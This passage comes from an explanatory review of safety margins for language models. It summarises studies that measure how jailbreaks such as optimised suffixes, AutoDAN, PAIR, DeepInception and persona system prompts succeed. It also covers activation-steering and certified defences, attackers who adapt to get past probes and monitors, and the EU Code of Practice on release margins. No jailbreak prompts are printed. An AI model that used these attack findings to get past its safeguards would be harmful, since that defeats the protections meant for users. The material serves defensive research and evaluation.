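| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |

The results on plain requests correctly predict that Llama is the hardest model to break. But Mistral and the two Qwen models change places under the templates, which multiply Mistral's harm probability by less than 4 and the Qwen models' by more than 200. An evaluator with only the first column could not tell that the Qwen models' margins would shrink so much more than Mistral's.

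Four models are too few to show how often such reversals happen. The first two columns also come from the same method, and the sampled answers can't confirm the reversal because three of the models reached 100%.

Kapoor and colleagues ran a more detailed test on individual prompts. They put 30 requests into each of the 18 templates, making 540 prompts per model, and estimated the harm probability of each prompt. They then sampled 100 full answers to each prompt and had a different judge model label them. The rank correlation between the estimated probability and the share of harmful answers was 0.53 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral, 0.72 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.73 for the larger one. The association remained after they adjusted for some requests and templates being more dangerous than others.

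These are good results for a method that examines only eight tokens, and the separate judge makes it less likely that shared labelling errors explain them. They show that the start of a model's answer predicts whether the rest will be unsafe. But every prompt already contained the template when the estimate was made, so the experiment doesn't show that a margin measured on the plain request predicts whether a later attack will succeed.

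The researchers also don't compare the tree with sampling a few answers, which would be a demanding test. If the true rates of harmful answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts, the share of harmful answers in a sample of two would have a linear correlation of about 0.70 with the share in 100 further answers. A sample of five would reach 0.84. The tree's linear correlations were 0.59 to 0.83, and each tree could need up to 256 judgements. The tree might do better where harmful answers are rare, since a few samples would then usually contain none.

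### The same attack under different system prompts

Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Even an ordinary system prompt can change how well an attack works. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* by testing seven open models with 50 harmful requests and three kinds of attack. They prepared each attack against a model in its default state, then reused it unchanged with five system prompts that each described a personality and were not meant to affect safety.

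Without an attack, the success rate was 0% in every state. The table shows the rates for one of the attacks on three of the models.

| Personality in the system prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 2% | 14% | 90% |
| Open | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| Conscientious | 58% | 14% | 86% |
| Extraverted | 16% | 18% | 38% |
| Agreeable | 10% | 6% | 52% |
| Neurotic | 44% | 22% | 72% |

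No personality is safe or dangerous in general. The conscientious prompt raises the attack's success rate from 2% to 58% for Llama-2-7B but makes no difference for Llama-2-13B. For Llama-3.1-8B, all five personalities lower the success rate. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raises the success rate above the default.

Prompts written for everyday use had similar effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "data analyst" and "English tutor", and found that the success rate for Llama-2-13B ranged from 4% to 64% across them.

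The jump from 2% to 58% depends on the choice of harmful requests. It also appeared in a larger set of 520 requests from the same source, where the conscientious prompt raised the rate from 1.5% to 54%. But on two other sets of requests, the same attack on the same model succeeded 0% of the time in every state. A simpler word-list judge scored those two sets, but the change of judge doesn't explain the difference, because the simpler judge also found a large jump, to 56%, on the original 50 requests. For Llama-2-13B, the success rate on the two other sets did vary across states, from 7% to 50% on one and from 2% to 14% on the other.

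A margin based on one greedy answer to each plain request would have been identical in all six states, so it could not have predicted the results under attack. Harm probabilities might have differed between the states before the attack, but Park and colleagues did not measure them.

The researchers looked for a predictor in the activations of Llama-2-13B under one attack. They recorded the activation at the end of each attacked prompt in all six states, which gave 300 examples, and trained a linear probe to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The probe's AUROC was about 0.97, so it almost always ranked a successful attack above a failed one. They also averaged the projections onto the probe's direction for each state, and these averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the states' attack success rates.

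The correlation of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because any probe that separates successful attacks from failed ones will tend to put the states in the right order. For example, if successful attacks have an average projection of 1 and failed ones an average of −1, a state with a 10% success rate averages −0.8 and a state with a 40% success rate averages −0.2. The AUROC may also be inflated. The same 50 requests recur in every state, so the test examples probably included requests that also appeared in the training data with a different system prompt.

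In a harder test, Park and colleagues used the probe trained on the personality prompts to predict results for the 15 role prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.89 and the correlation to 0.61, compared with 0.94 and 0.85 when they both trained and tested on role prompts. The direction therefore carries over only partly to new system prompts. It remains untested on new attacks, and the activations already included the effect of the attack.

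Park and colleagues state that their results don't show that the direction causes the outcomes. Showing that would require moving activations along the direction and checking whether the answers changed. Kirch and colleagues did this with their own probes and could make harmful answers more or less common, so some features that predict whether an attack succeeds also influence it. Nonlinear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones.

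### Does a successful jailbreak lower the internal harm signal?

If jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless in the model's activations, the strength of the harm signal in those activations could serve as a safety margin. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested this idea in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* with 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They had ChatGPT rewrite each request as a harmless one with similar wording, then subtracted the average activation for the harmless versions from the average for the harmful ones. They measured the harm signal as the cosine similarity between the resulting direction and a prompt's activation.

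In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the signal at the end of the prompt. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

The size of the drop was a poor guide to how often a jailbreak worked. A poem-based jailbreak caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. Another jailbreak caused a fairly small drop in Qwen 14B and succeeded about 96% of the time. The researchers also averaged the drop over successful attempts only. If failed attempts lower the signal just as much, an evaluator can't use the drop to tell which attempts will succeed.

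Ball and colleagues have stronger evidence that the signal plays a causal role. For each kind of jailbreak, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average change in activation that the jailbreak produces. They subtracted this vector from the model's activations while it answered jailbreak prompts of various kinds that had previously succeeded. The table shows how many of these prompts still succeeded after subtracting the full vectors, the vectors with the harm direction removed, or a random vector of the same length.

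| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harm direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

In the first three models, the vectors lose much of their effect when the harm direction is removed, so lowering the harm signal seems to be an important part of how the jailbreaks work. Something else also contributes, because the reduced vectors still stop more attempts than random vectors do. In MPT 7B, removing the harm direction makes almost no difference, so jailbreaks of that model must work mainly in some other way.

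The exceptions may arise because models represent harm and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal without lowering the harm signal. However, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that some persuasion-based jailbreaks do reverse the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) compares the harm and refusal directions at each layer and finds that they diverge in some, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

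The jailbreak vectors worked across very different kinds of jailbreak, which Ball and colleagues take as evidence of a shared mechanism. This result is compatible with the failure of Kirch and colleagues' probes on unfamiliar attacks. A strong push along a shared direction may restore refusal in nearly every case, even if a prompt's position along that direction poorly predicts whether the attack will succeed.

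### Predicting one model from others

An evaluator with records of many earlier models can ask which of them a new model resembles. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, turn this resemblance into a distance. They send the same prompts to every model and use an embedding, which converts a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, on each answer. For m prompts, the distance between two models is

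distance = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₘ²) / m),

where d₁ is the distance between the two models' average embedded answers to the first prompt, d₂ the same for the second, and so on. If two models give equivalent answers to three prompts and answers one unit apart to a fourth, the distance is √(1/4) = 0.5.

Helm and colleagues use distances between models rather than the distance from a model to a boundary. They place all the models in an eight-dimensional space based on these distances, then predict a new model's attack success rate from its position relative to models whose rates evaluators have already measured by attacking them.

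The researchers tested the distance method on 79 models and 2,622 attack prompts. In each of 200 random splits, 50 models served as references and the other 29 as new models. The researchers varied the number of prompts sent to each new model from 1 to 100 and compared the distance method with two alternatives.

The simplest alternative is to count how many of the same prompts succeed. The other is the Rasch model, which comes from the theory of school tests. It gives each AI model a susceptibility s and each attack prompt a difficulty d, and assumes that

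probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − s)).

For an AI model with a susceptibility of 0, a prompt with a difficulty of 2 succeeds 12% of the time and one with a difficulty of −1 succeeds 73% of the time. An AI model that fails on two of five hard prompts therefore gets a higher susceptibility than one that fails on two of five easy ones. The difficulties come from the reference models' results.

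With five prompts, the distance method's average error was 3.1 percentage points lower than counting's. With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model alone was more accurate than the distance method alone. The distance still added information, since combining all three methods gave an average error of 10.8 points with five prompts, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model.

Combining distance with counting quickly loses its advantage over counting alone as more attacks are run. The combination beat counting alone by 5.2 points with five prompts, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with 50, so an evaluator who can run 50 attacks gains almost nothing from knowing the model's neighbours. The average weight the combination gave the count rose from 17% with one prompt to 84% with 50.

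Helm and colleagues repeated the analysis with two judges (a word list and GPT-4o-mini) and reached similar conclusions. When they calculated distances using only answers to harmless prompts, the predictions were about as accurate as those from a typical category of harmful prompts. Some of a model's susceptibility can therefore be predicted before anyone attacks it, at least for models similar to those already tested.

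That condition may be easy to meet in this experiment, because random splits often put closely related models on both sides, and the models include three versions of GPT-4o. With five prompts, the combination of distance and counting predicted results better than the average for other models from the same provider, which partly addresses this concern. Predicting the results of a later generation of models, or of a provider with no models in the reference group, would be a harder test. All the attack prompts also came from one collection, so the study shows that predictions carry over between subjects such as hate speech and cybercrime, but doesn't show whether they carry over between methods of attack.

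In a second experiment, the researchers tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% across them. This supports Park and colleagues' finding that a model doesn't have a single margin, although some of the system prompts contained explicit safety instructions. The combined method again helped find the most susceptible quarter of the configurations. Its average precision, the typical share of flagged configurations that belonged in that quarter, was 0.62 with five prompts and 0.86 with 50. Flagging at random would score about 0.25.

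### Attackers who know the measure

The attackers in these experiments had no reason to manipulate the margin. An attacker who knows how it is calculated could search for prompts that keep the margin large and still produce harmful answers, and a correlation found on older attacks might then no longer hold. Gradient masking misled evaluators of image classifiers in a similar way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks adapted to 12 published language model defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

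The objection is most serious when a developer uses the margin as an alarm that blocks suspicious prompts. If an evaluator uses it only to forecast failures before release, an attacker gains nothing by making the margin look large. But an attacker can still make the forecast wrong by using a method the measure doesn't cover, as the unfamiliar attacks did with Kirch and colleagues' probes.

Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this question by making the margin depend on the attack budget. They define a model's susceptibility after q queries as the highest harm probability across the original prompt and every prompt the attacker has tried so far. Qwen2.5-7B's susceptibility rises from 0.004 for the plain request to 0.907 after 18 templates. Plotted against the number of queries, susceptibility never falls, and the curve shows how quickly the margin disappears. However, the curve applies only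 to the attacker tested, and a better one could reach the same harm probability with fewer queries.

Another reply is that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it costs too much. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources. They accept that security can rest on the cost of an attack, as it does in cryptography, but not if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break the defence in a day. An evaluator who relies on cost would therefore have to state the margin in money or computing time and estimate what attackers can afford.

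Developers can also combine measures that fail in different ways. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with separate classifier models that read the text. A classifier's errors were less correlated with the probe's than with another classifier's, and combining the two types made the system more robust. But the paper measured these correlations on a particular set of attacks, and an attacker who knows about both checks can look for prompts that pass both.

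Some attacks succeed even without that extra knowledge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested a range of probes and prompted language models for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Adversarial attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time against each one, a high enough rate for an attacker who can make many attempts.

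## Does enlarging the margin make a model harder to break, and can a margin be guaranteed?

A correlation between margin and robustness doesn't show that the margin causes the robustness. Thorough safety training might move a model's activations away from the boundary and also make the model robust in some unrelated way. Changing the distance directly is a stronger test. If distance from the boundary protects a model, increasing it should lower the success rate of attacks, including attacks that weren't used to design the change.

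The test also has to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything or produces only gibberish has an attack success rate of zero.

### Clamping activations

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, for about 32,500 prompts. Harmful requests that the model refused formed a cluster, and most jailbreak prompts fell outside it. The researchers infer that the model detects harm only when a prompt's activations fall within a closed region around the cluster, whose edge they call the safety boundary. On this view, a harmful request is least dangerous when its activations lie deep among those of other harmful requests.

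Their defence pulls extreme activation values back towards the average. Each value x at a chosen layer becomes

new value = μ + α × tanh(β × (x − μ)),

where μ is the layer's average value for 400 harmful requests, and α and β are settings. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. If μ is 0, α is 2 and β is 0.5, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.49, but a value of 10 becomes 2.0. An automated search selected the layers and settings, using one attack that adds the same optimised suffix to every request.

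The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that two models refused under four attacks, with and without the clamp.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B, clamped | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimised for each request | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Evolved readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
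| Nested stories (DeepInception) | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

The clamp helped against every attack, which is evidence that the activations play a causal role. But on Vicuna it worked best against the suffix attack, which is similar to the one used for tuning. Gao and colleagues report an average refusal rate above 98% in their summary, but in their largest test the average was 86.5%, and the rate against AutoDAN was only 20.8%.

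The AutoDAN result also casts doubt on the proposed boundary. The researchers drew a ball around the activations of harmful requests, large enough to contain 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of jailbreak activations were inside the ball without the clamp, but all of them were inside with it, for every kind of jailbreak. Vicuna still failed to refuse more than half of the AutoDAN prompts, so moving an activation inside this boundary is not enough to restore refusal.

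A word list decided whether the model had refused, so the refusal rates have the usual errors of keyword matching. The researchers did not count how often the model refused harmless requests. They had GPT-4o-mini rate Vicuna's answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions, and the average rose only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5. A simpler defence, which asks the model to analyse the intention behind a request before answering, made Vicuna refuse every request in the table under all four attacks, but it lowered the average rating of ordinary answers to 2.69.

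### Steering only the harmful prompts

Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to avoid this by making the push depend on the prompt:

new activation = h + λ × Δh,

where h is the original activation, λ is the strength of the push and Δ is a matrix fitted to examples. The fitting makes Δh close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones.

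A two-coordinate example shows how one matrix can do both. Suppose harmless activations vary only in their first coordinate, as in (5, 0), while harmful ones also have a second coordinate of about 2, as in (3, 2). Let the refusal direction be (−4, 2). A matrix with the rows (0, −2) and (0, 1) multiplies the first coordinate by zero. It turns (5, 0) into (0, 0), so the harmless prompt gets no push, and it turns (3, 2) into (−4, 2), the full refusal direction. Real harmless activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues ignore their variation in the directions where it is smallest.

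The experiments tested three models with seven attacks on 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They also measured how often the models answered harmless requests that look risky.

| Model | Steering | Attacks refused, average | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Every prompt | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 93% | 91% |
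| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 21% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Every prompt | 100% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Every prompt | 99% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% |

Steering every prompt with the same push stopped nearly all the attacks on all three models, which is the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but it also made the models almost useless. Even Qwen, which still answered most of the harmless requests, fell from 67% to 2% on a set of maths problems. AlphaSteer kept most of the protection and reduced the share of harmless requests answered by one to three percentage points, and Qwen still solved 65% of the maths problems. Its weakest result was on requests written in code, where Llama's refusal rate rose from zero to 63%.

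The two-coordinate example also shows how an attacker might get around this defence. If a disguised harmful request has the activation (3, 0.2), the matrix gives it only a tenth of the full push. The defence works against a harmful prompt only to the extent that the prompt's activation still differs from those of harmless prompts.

### A safe region with many faces

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses several boundaries at once. The safe region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each face sets a limit on one combination of features computed from the activations. With two features and the limits x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3, the point (2, 2.5) is safe and lies 0.5 from the nearest face. The point (6, 1) breaks the limit on x, and the smallest correction moves it to (4, 1).

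Training pushes safe examples inside every face of the safe region by a set margin and unsafe examples outside at least one face by the same margin. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) builds on this method. During generation, the software checks the activation at one layer before each token and looks for the smallest change that would bring it into the safe region. This change stops at the face, so the corrected activation has no margin. The software can push activations deeper inside, but Chen and colleagues switched this off for one of their three models, Ministral 8B.

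They trained each polytope on the three attacks that worked best against the model, then tested it on nine. One of the nine, Adaptive Attack, was never used in training. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Average of the other eight attacks | With steering | Adaptive Attack | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0% | 0.05% | 60% | 2% |
| Ministral 8B | 50.2% | 1.7% | 100% | 14% |
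| Qwen2 1.5B | 18.5% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |

The protection carried over well to most unfamiliar attacks. On Ministral, the average success rate of the five attacks other than the top three and Adaptive Attack fell from 41% to 1.7%. But on Qwen, Adaptive Attack still succeeded every time, which is hidden by the average success rate of 11.8% over all nine attacks.

How accurately a boundary classifies examples is a poor guide to how well it works for steering, in which software moves activations across the boundary. Chen and colleagues also steered the models with an ordinary neural network classifier. On Llama 2, it classified 97% of test examples correctly, compared with 91% for the polytope. Yet a suffix attack succeeded 27% of the time with the classifier and only 0.4% with the polytope. On Ministral, steering with the classifier raised the success rate of another attack from 48% to 74%.

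Steering changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues did not report how many harmless requests the steered models refused, but another of their experiments suggests that the polytope raises many false alarms on Ministral. Ministral's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5% when the software inserted "Sorry" instead of correcting the activation. Ministral's steered answers were also often incoherent under attack, so damaged text may explain part of the fall in attack success.

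### Attackers who respond to the change

None of these three studies reports an attack designed to defeat its own defence. Adaptive Attack adapts to the model under attack, but Chen and colleagues don't describe adapting it to the steering. Testing against attacks tailored to the defence matters because Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt can break most published defences.

Suppose a harmful request lies 2 units from the boundary and an attack succeeds by moving it 3 units. A defence that enlarges the margin to 4 units stops that attack. But if the attacker could have moved the request 5 units and stopped at 3 only because that was enough, the defence only makes the attacker search a little longer. To find out how much protection the extra distance gives, an evaluator would have to rerun the search against the defended model and compare the effort required with and without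 the defence.

The three experiments show that activations affect refusal and that moving them can stop existing attacks, including some unfamiliar ones. They don't show how much harder the models are to break for an attacker who knows about the change.

### Barrier functions

A guarantee would remove the need to guess what an attacker might try. To keep vehicles away from obstacles, control engineers use a barrier function, a score that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car, the score could be the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The controller limits how fast the score can shrink, so the car has to slow down as it gets closer.

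Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, apply this rule to text. Let h be the score of the text so far. The software permits a new token only if

h(text with the new token) ≥ γ × h(text so far),

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, the rule blocks only tokens that would make the text unsafe. At γ = 1, the score may never fall.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the text starts with a score of 0.80.

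| Step | Current score | Lowest score allowed next | Scores of the candidate tokens | Score of the chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35, 0.10, −0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.20, −0.10 | 0.20 |

At the first step, the rule blocks the token that scores 0.30 because the score would fall too fast, even though the text would still be safe. After k steps, the score is at least 0.80 × 0.5ᵏ, so it can't become negative. The score also can't become negative for any other prompt that starts with a positive score, as long as the rule permits at least one token at every step.

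The experiments steered the model toward cheerful text and did not test resistance to jailbreaks. A classifier that labels text as positive, neutral or negative provided the score, and Llama 3 8B continued one opening sentence 100 times under each setting. When the method blocked only the tokens that made the score negative, it rejected an average of 210 tokens per text. With γ at 0.2, the average fell to 138, which suggests that steering early avoids some corrections later.

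That advantage was less consistent in a larger test. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) used 50 openings from Reddit. The filter rejected 368 tokens per text at γ = 0, 299 at γ = 0.2 and 469 at γ = 0.4. At γ = 1 it rejected about 10,500, and some of the text degenerated into strings of hashtags. Most settings added 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per token to a baseline of 0.11.

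The same test shows how much the guarantee depends on the judge. The filtered text stayed positive according to the filter's own classifier, as guaranteed, but GPT-5 mini rated it only modestly higher than unfiltered text. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average positiveness rating for the finished texts was 0.24 without the filter and between 0.35 and 0.39 with filter settings from 0 to 0.8.

One reason may be that the classifier learned from complete texts, but the filter uses it to score unfinished sentences. A sentence can also start badly and end well, as in Miyaoka and Inoue's example of telling someone they are clumsy but have high aspirations. The researchers therefore also tried checking three tokens at a time, which made the text more natural but took longer.

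Later systems apply barriers in other places. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned safety classifiers on the model's activations as the barriers. *RBCBF* combines barrier control with backtracking to an earlier point in the answer, because correcting only the latest tokens can let the same violation recur.

### Guaranteeing a minimum distance

A standard barrier guarantees that the score never becomes negative, but not that it stays a useful distance above zero. In the example above, the lowest permitted score after ten steps is less than 0.001.

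Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum distance, ε. They use a penalty that grows without limit as the score h falls towards ε, such as

penalty = ln(h / (h − ε)).

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 at a score of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101. The controller keeps the penalty bounded, so the score can't reach 0.1. If the score drops below a chosen target, the controller also has to bring it back towards the target.

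The proof applies to a simplified model of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It treats the passage through the layers as continuous motion and leaves out random sampling. The controller acts only on the first token, an approach taken from *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, which proved that this is enough to make any score that meets mild conditions a barrier. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) explains that the result holds for almost every choice of the model's weights. A particular model could still be an exception, so Singh and colleagues require a separate check of the weights in use.

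Errors in the scoring function reduce the guaranteed margin. The method needs this function to be smooth, so a developer may have to replace the real classifier with a smooth approximation. If the two never differ by more than η, a guaranteed margin of ε on the approximation becomes ε − η on the real classifier. A margin of 0.10 falls to 0.07 if the error is at most 0.03, and no guaranteed margin remains if the error can reach 0.15. The same subtraction applies to any difference between the classifier and what people would call harmful, but nobody has proven a limit on that difference.

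In a simulation with two tokens, the new controller's median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a standard barrier, but it used about 56 times as much control effort. Even without disturbances, 1.3% of the 150 runs came closer than the guaranteed minimum of 0.10, though none crossed the boundary. Singh and colleagues suspect the cause is that the software updates the control at intervals, whereas the proof assumes continuous updates. They then added an adversarial disturbance, without the extra tightening that their proof requires for disturbances. At one strength, 18% of runs crossed the boundary, compared with 55% for the standard barrier. At twice that strength, the figures were 65% and 78%. Doyle's counterexample likewise showed control engineers that a guarantee for the model of a system can fail on the system itself.

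### Certified defences for prompts

Another kind of guarantee covers changes to the prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) presents erase-and-check, a method that uses a safety filter to label prompts harmful or harmless. In its simplest form, the method deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a fixed limit. It runs the filter on the original and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

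To prove this, suppose the filter flags a harmful request and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end. If the limit is 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter flags it and the method rejects the prompt. This holds whichever tokens the attacker chose and whether or not the attacker knows about the defence. None of the activation defences offers a comparable guarantee.

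The paper covers three kinds of attacker: one who adds tokens at the end of the prompt, one who inserts a block of tokens anywhere, and one who scatters tokens throughout. For a 40-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens, the method must check 21 versions of the prompt for tokens at the end, 611 for a block, and about 620 billion for scattered tokens. In practice, the limit for scattered tokens therefore has to be much lower. A limit of three requires 10,701 checks.

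More checks also mean more wrongly rejected prompts. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks reject 19% of harmless prompts and 611 checks reject nearly all. Shortened versions of one prompt resemble each other, so the errors are not independent and the real figures should be lower. Even so, the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the limit rises, especially when Llama 2 is the filter. It names running time as the method's main limitation.

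Randomised smoothing, which certifies image classifiers, has a counterpart for prompts called SmoothLLM. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Ministral, it reduced the success rate of a suffix attack from 67.5% to 32%, but Adaptive Attack still succeeded 97% of the time. On Llama 2, SmoothLLM raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 1.0% to 6.5%.

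Erase-and-check inherits every mistake of its filter. If the filter recognises 90% of harmful requests in their plain form, the certificate covers only those, and an attacker can choose a request from the other 10%. The certificate also covers only added tokens, up to the limit, so it doesn't apply when an attacker replaces a word or rephrases the whole request. Even the innocent paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested could make a harmful answer much more likely.

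## How do developers and regulators use safety margins in release decisions?

A company has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can be certain how it will behave. Its risk assessment may be wrong, so it keeps a safety margin, a gap between the assessed risk and the highest risk it will accept. Engineers use a factor of safety for the same reason.

Release decisions usually start from what a model could do if its refusals failed, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies test for these dangerous capabilities and compare the results with a threshold. The safety margin is the gap between the two, whereas activation margins and harm probabilities describe how close a model is to giving a harmful answer. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add stronger safeguards or hold the model back.

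### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

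The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Measure 4.1 covers "systemic risks", which include large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. For most of these risks, a company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then decides whether each risk is acceptable, and the decision has to include a safety margin. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty in:

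- the sources of risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, since testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do (under-elicitation), or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, since someone may get around them or switch them off.

Measurements of harm probability and attack success mostly help show how well a model's refusals hold up, but they don't show how dangerous the model would be without those refusals.

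Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, and then assess the model again.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to detail its margins in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must also describe the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The company can send it through a private channel, so the public may never see the margins.

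The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or give a formula for calculating it. On the same test, one company could keep a margin of 2 percentage points and another a margin of 20, and both could call their choice appropriate. The AI Office would have to judge each company's justification.

### How the allowance decides the result

Suppose a company sets its threshold at 50% on a test of dangerous tasks, and its new model scores 35%, leaving a gap of 15 points. The company then adds one allowance for under-elicitation and another for progress before the next test.

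| Allowance for under-elicitation | Allowance for progress | Adjusted score | Below the 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 35% | Yes |
| 5 points | 5 points | 45% | Yes |
| 10 points | 5 points | 50% | No |
| 10 points | 10 points | 55% | No |

The model and its measured score are the same in every row, so the company's conclusion depends entirely on the allowances.

Experiments can help set safety margins. For example, a company can draw out more of a model's ability by letting it try each task twice. If every task has a 35% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the score rises to 58%, above the threshold. If the model always solves the same 35% of tasks and never solves the rest, a second attempt adds nothing. The company can find out which case is closer to the truth by running the test again.

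The allowance for progress depends on how often the company tests. Suppose the score rises by 8 points each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. A company that tests at every doubling needs an allowance of 8 points. One that waits for a fourfold increase needs 16, which would put this model over the threshold even with no allowance for under-elicitation.

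The company could also treat the allowances as uncertain and calculate a reliability index, as engineers do for a beam. Suppose it expects better elicitation to add 6 points and progress to add 5, with standard deviations of 4 and 3. If the test has 100 tasks, the measured score has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The expected score by the next test is 46%. If the errors are independent, its standard deviation is √(4.8² + 4² + 3²) = 6.9 points. The threshold is 0.58 standard deviations above the expected score, so the reliability index is 0.58 and the model has about a 28% chance of reaching the threshold.

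This calculation still depends on judgement, though it looks more objective than the table. If the company expected better elicitation to add 12 points instead of 6, the chance would rise to 61%. The company would also have to decide how large a chance it can accept.

### Buffers in company frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for companies that want to follow the Code. Its passage on margins repeats the Code's list of uncertainties and gives no number, but other parts are more exact. A model reaches the template's tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template has the company run quick tests each time effective compute doubles. As an example of an overall limit, it cites a chance of no more than 10%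 per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

A company that copied this template might not have an adequate margin. In the November 2025 version, METR states that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, expressed the margin in effective compute. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase and to keep a sixfold safety buffer, so a model just short of the warning level would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. At the next test, after a fourfold increase, the model would still be short of the danger level by a factor of 1.5. Compute is a convenient unit because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The buffer fails if a capability appears suddenly instead of growing steadily with compute.

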